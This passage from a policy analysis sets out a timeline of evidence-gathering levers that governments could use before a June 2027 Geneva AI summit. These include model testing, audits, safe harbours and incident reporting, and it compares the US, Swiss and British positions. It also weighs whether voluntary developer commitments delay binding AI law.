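On 6 December 2026, a government has 197 days until the Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027. It can't spend all of them collecting evidence. Suppose officials need the last 30 days to check the findings, take out details that would help attackers, and brief other delegations. The evidence then has to arrive by 22 May, which is 167 days away. For each lever,

latest start = 22 May − lead time

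A request to developers that takes 60 days, slightly longer than the one before Bletchley, can go out as late as 23 March. An 11-week audit must start by 6 March. A new testing team that needs 18 weeks, as the British taskforce did, must start by 16 January. That is 41 days away, with Christmas in between, so a government that has not already found the money and a chair will probably miss that date.

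It is already too late to use some levers. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report took just over six months, so a new review on that scale would miss the May cut-off. Ministers could instead use the report's third edition if it appears by then. Formal expert panels are also slow, and RAND published its Delphi study about 13 months after the last round.

What a government can bring to the Geneva summit also depends on whether it hosts major developers. The table uses the US as an example of a country that does and Switzerland as an example of one that does not.

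| Lever | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| State testing | Findings by June, including on unreleased models | Findings by June on open-weight and public models; on unreleased models only if developers agree |
| Request for test results | Findings by June | Findings by June from developers that choose to answer |
| Safe harbour | Findings by June on public products | The same, if developers extend the promise to Swiss researchers |
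| Voluntary audit | Findings by June if auditors start in January | Whatever the auditors and developers publish |
| Contract condition | Notices and tests under existing contracts by June | Findings by June only from a contract signed in the next few months; otherwise an announcement |
| Incident reporting | Confidential reports to state officials by June | An announcement of contact points and a common form |
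| New law on disclosure, testing or audits | An announcement; findings in 2028 or later | An announcement; findings in 2028 or later |
| Research grants | An announcement; findings probably in 2028 | An announcement; findings probably in 2028 |

For the US, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than time. It has the companies, the testers and a finished testing scheme. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that when the White House said in August that the scheme was ready, it didn't disclose the metrics or when companies would start using it. The Commerce Department's testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Next June, American officials may well know a good deal about the newest models while the other delegations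 know none of it. The White House could fix this in days by publishing short summaries of its tests, as AISI does, and leaving out the classified methods.

Switzerland, by contrast, can publish whatever it finds, but it has little power over the developers and, being outside the EU, can't use the Commission's powers. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that participants at an April roundtable thought Switzerland's advantage lay in trusted convening and practical governance, not in scale. This suggests a modest plan that starts now. In December, the Swiss government could write to developers asking for specific test results, such as the success rate on a particular set of cyber tasks with safeguards off, and for a safe harbour covering researchers everywhere. From January to April, a few specialists could test public models with AISI's software.

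The World Internet Conference notes that testing bodies from several countries have formed a network and already run joint tests. A joint test this spring could become one of the "Road to Geneva" events, which the Swiss Federal Office of Communications says organisers can announce on the summit's website. A result from testers in six countries would also persuade more delegations than the same result from one country.

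Britain falls between the two. It has a strong testing body and can publish the results, so it could bring findings about unreleased models to the Geneva summit, unless the US government again asks developers to wait.

Several measures are useful even though a summit can only announce them. At most seven of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for warning one another about AI incidents, and ministers could agree on a list of contact points and a common reporting form without a new treaty. Ministers would learn nothing about a model from the announcement in June, but a hospital in Kenya might get a warning in August because of it.

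### Which levers depend on others

Some levers can fail if the government hasn't used others first. Funding has to come before testing, as it did for the British taskforce. A right to test models under a government contract is of little use until somebody can design the tests. A safe harbour has to come before grants for research on public chatbots, or developers may close the researchers' accounts.

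Audits have more prerequisites than any other lever. An auditor needs a published framework or some other definite claim to check, and company staff who aren't afraid to answer questions. For the most serious risks, someone also has to fund research into methods that don't yet exist. A law that requires audits before these things are in place will probably produce weak audits.

A new law is the slowest lever, so a government that wants one by the 2028 summit should begin drafting it this winter, while it writes to developers and hires testers. The early steps can then improve the later ones. If the replies to the letter show that no developer tests for some danger, the testers can spend the spring on it. If a company refuses to share a result that its rivals share, the people drafting the law will know to require its disclosure.

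*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that policy should both use scientific evidence and help to generate it. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Californian expert report also presents its principles as a package rather than as alternatives. A small ministry may have two people for all of this work, which makes a package harder to carry out. It should probably send the letter, ask for the safe harbour and leave the rest to a larger ally.

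The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (September 2024) compared the £400 million set aside for AISI until the end of the decade with £10 million for building up existing regulators. This imbalance matters because if AISI finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice, somebody at the health regulator has to understand the finding and act on it. The paper, which drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended that the first AI bill build regulators' capacity to do this and leave details such as thresholds and model access to expert bodies that could update them.

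### Do voluntary steps delay binding ones?

Many critics fear that voluntary commitments take the place of laws. A minister who can point to a signed promise has less need to spend time on a bill, and a company that has made one can argue that a law is unnecessary. Defenders reply that voluntary steps prepare for laws, because officials and companies find out which duties work before they become compulsory.

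British experience supports the critics. In 2024 the government was drafting a bill that would reportedly have made developers' voluntary commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body. The Tony Blair Institute advised it not to rush. More than two years later the UK has no such law, and on 6 December 2026 the business secretary rejected compulsory testing before release. The voluntary system made that decision easier, because Britain was still getting most of the models it wanted to test.

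American experience at least partly supports the defenders of voluntary commitments. In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS in July 2023, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) said that developers had already adopted many good practices voluntarily. They recommended that the government make those practices a condition of its contracts and that Congress create a regulator to enforce minimum standards. Congress hasn't created one, but California and New York now require safety frameworks much like those that developers first wrote voluntarily. The legislators would have had a harder job without these examples.

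Some promises are harder to turn into law than others, as the Tony Blair Institute's paper also warned. A duty to publish a framework is clear, but a duty not to release a model with intolerable risks is unclear until somebody decides what is intolerable and how to measure it. Voluntary practice has helped a lot with the first kind of promise and not much with the second.

It is hard to say how much voluntary steps delay legislation, because governments that are reluctant to legislate are also the most likely to choose them. Britain might have had no AI law in 2026 even if no developer had promised anything.

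A government can limit the danger by setting a deadline for its request. It could ask developers in January for specific test results by 1 April, and say that if any leading company refuses, ministers will open a consultation in Geneva on a legal power to demand them. The threat takes almost no effort to make, but it only works if developers believe it, and a government that has just said on television that it won't make testing compulsory will find it hard to convince them.
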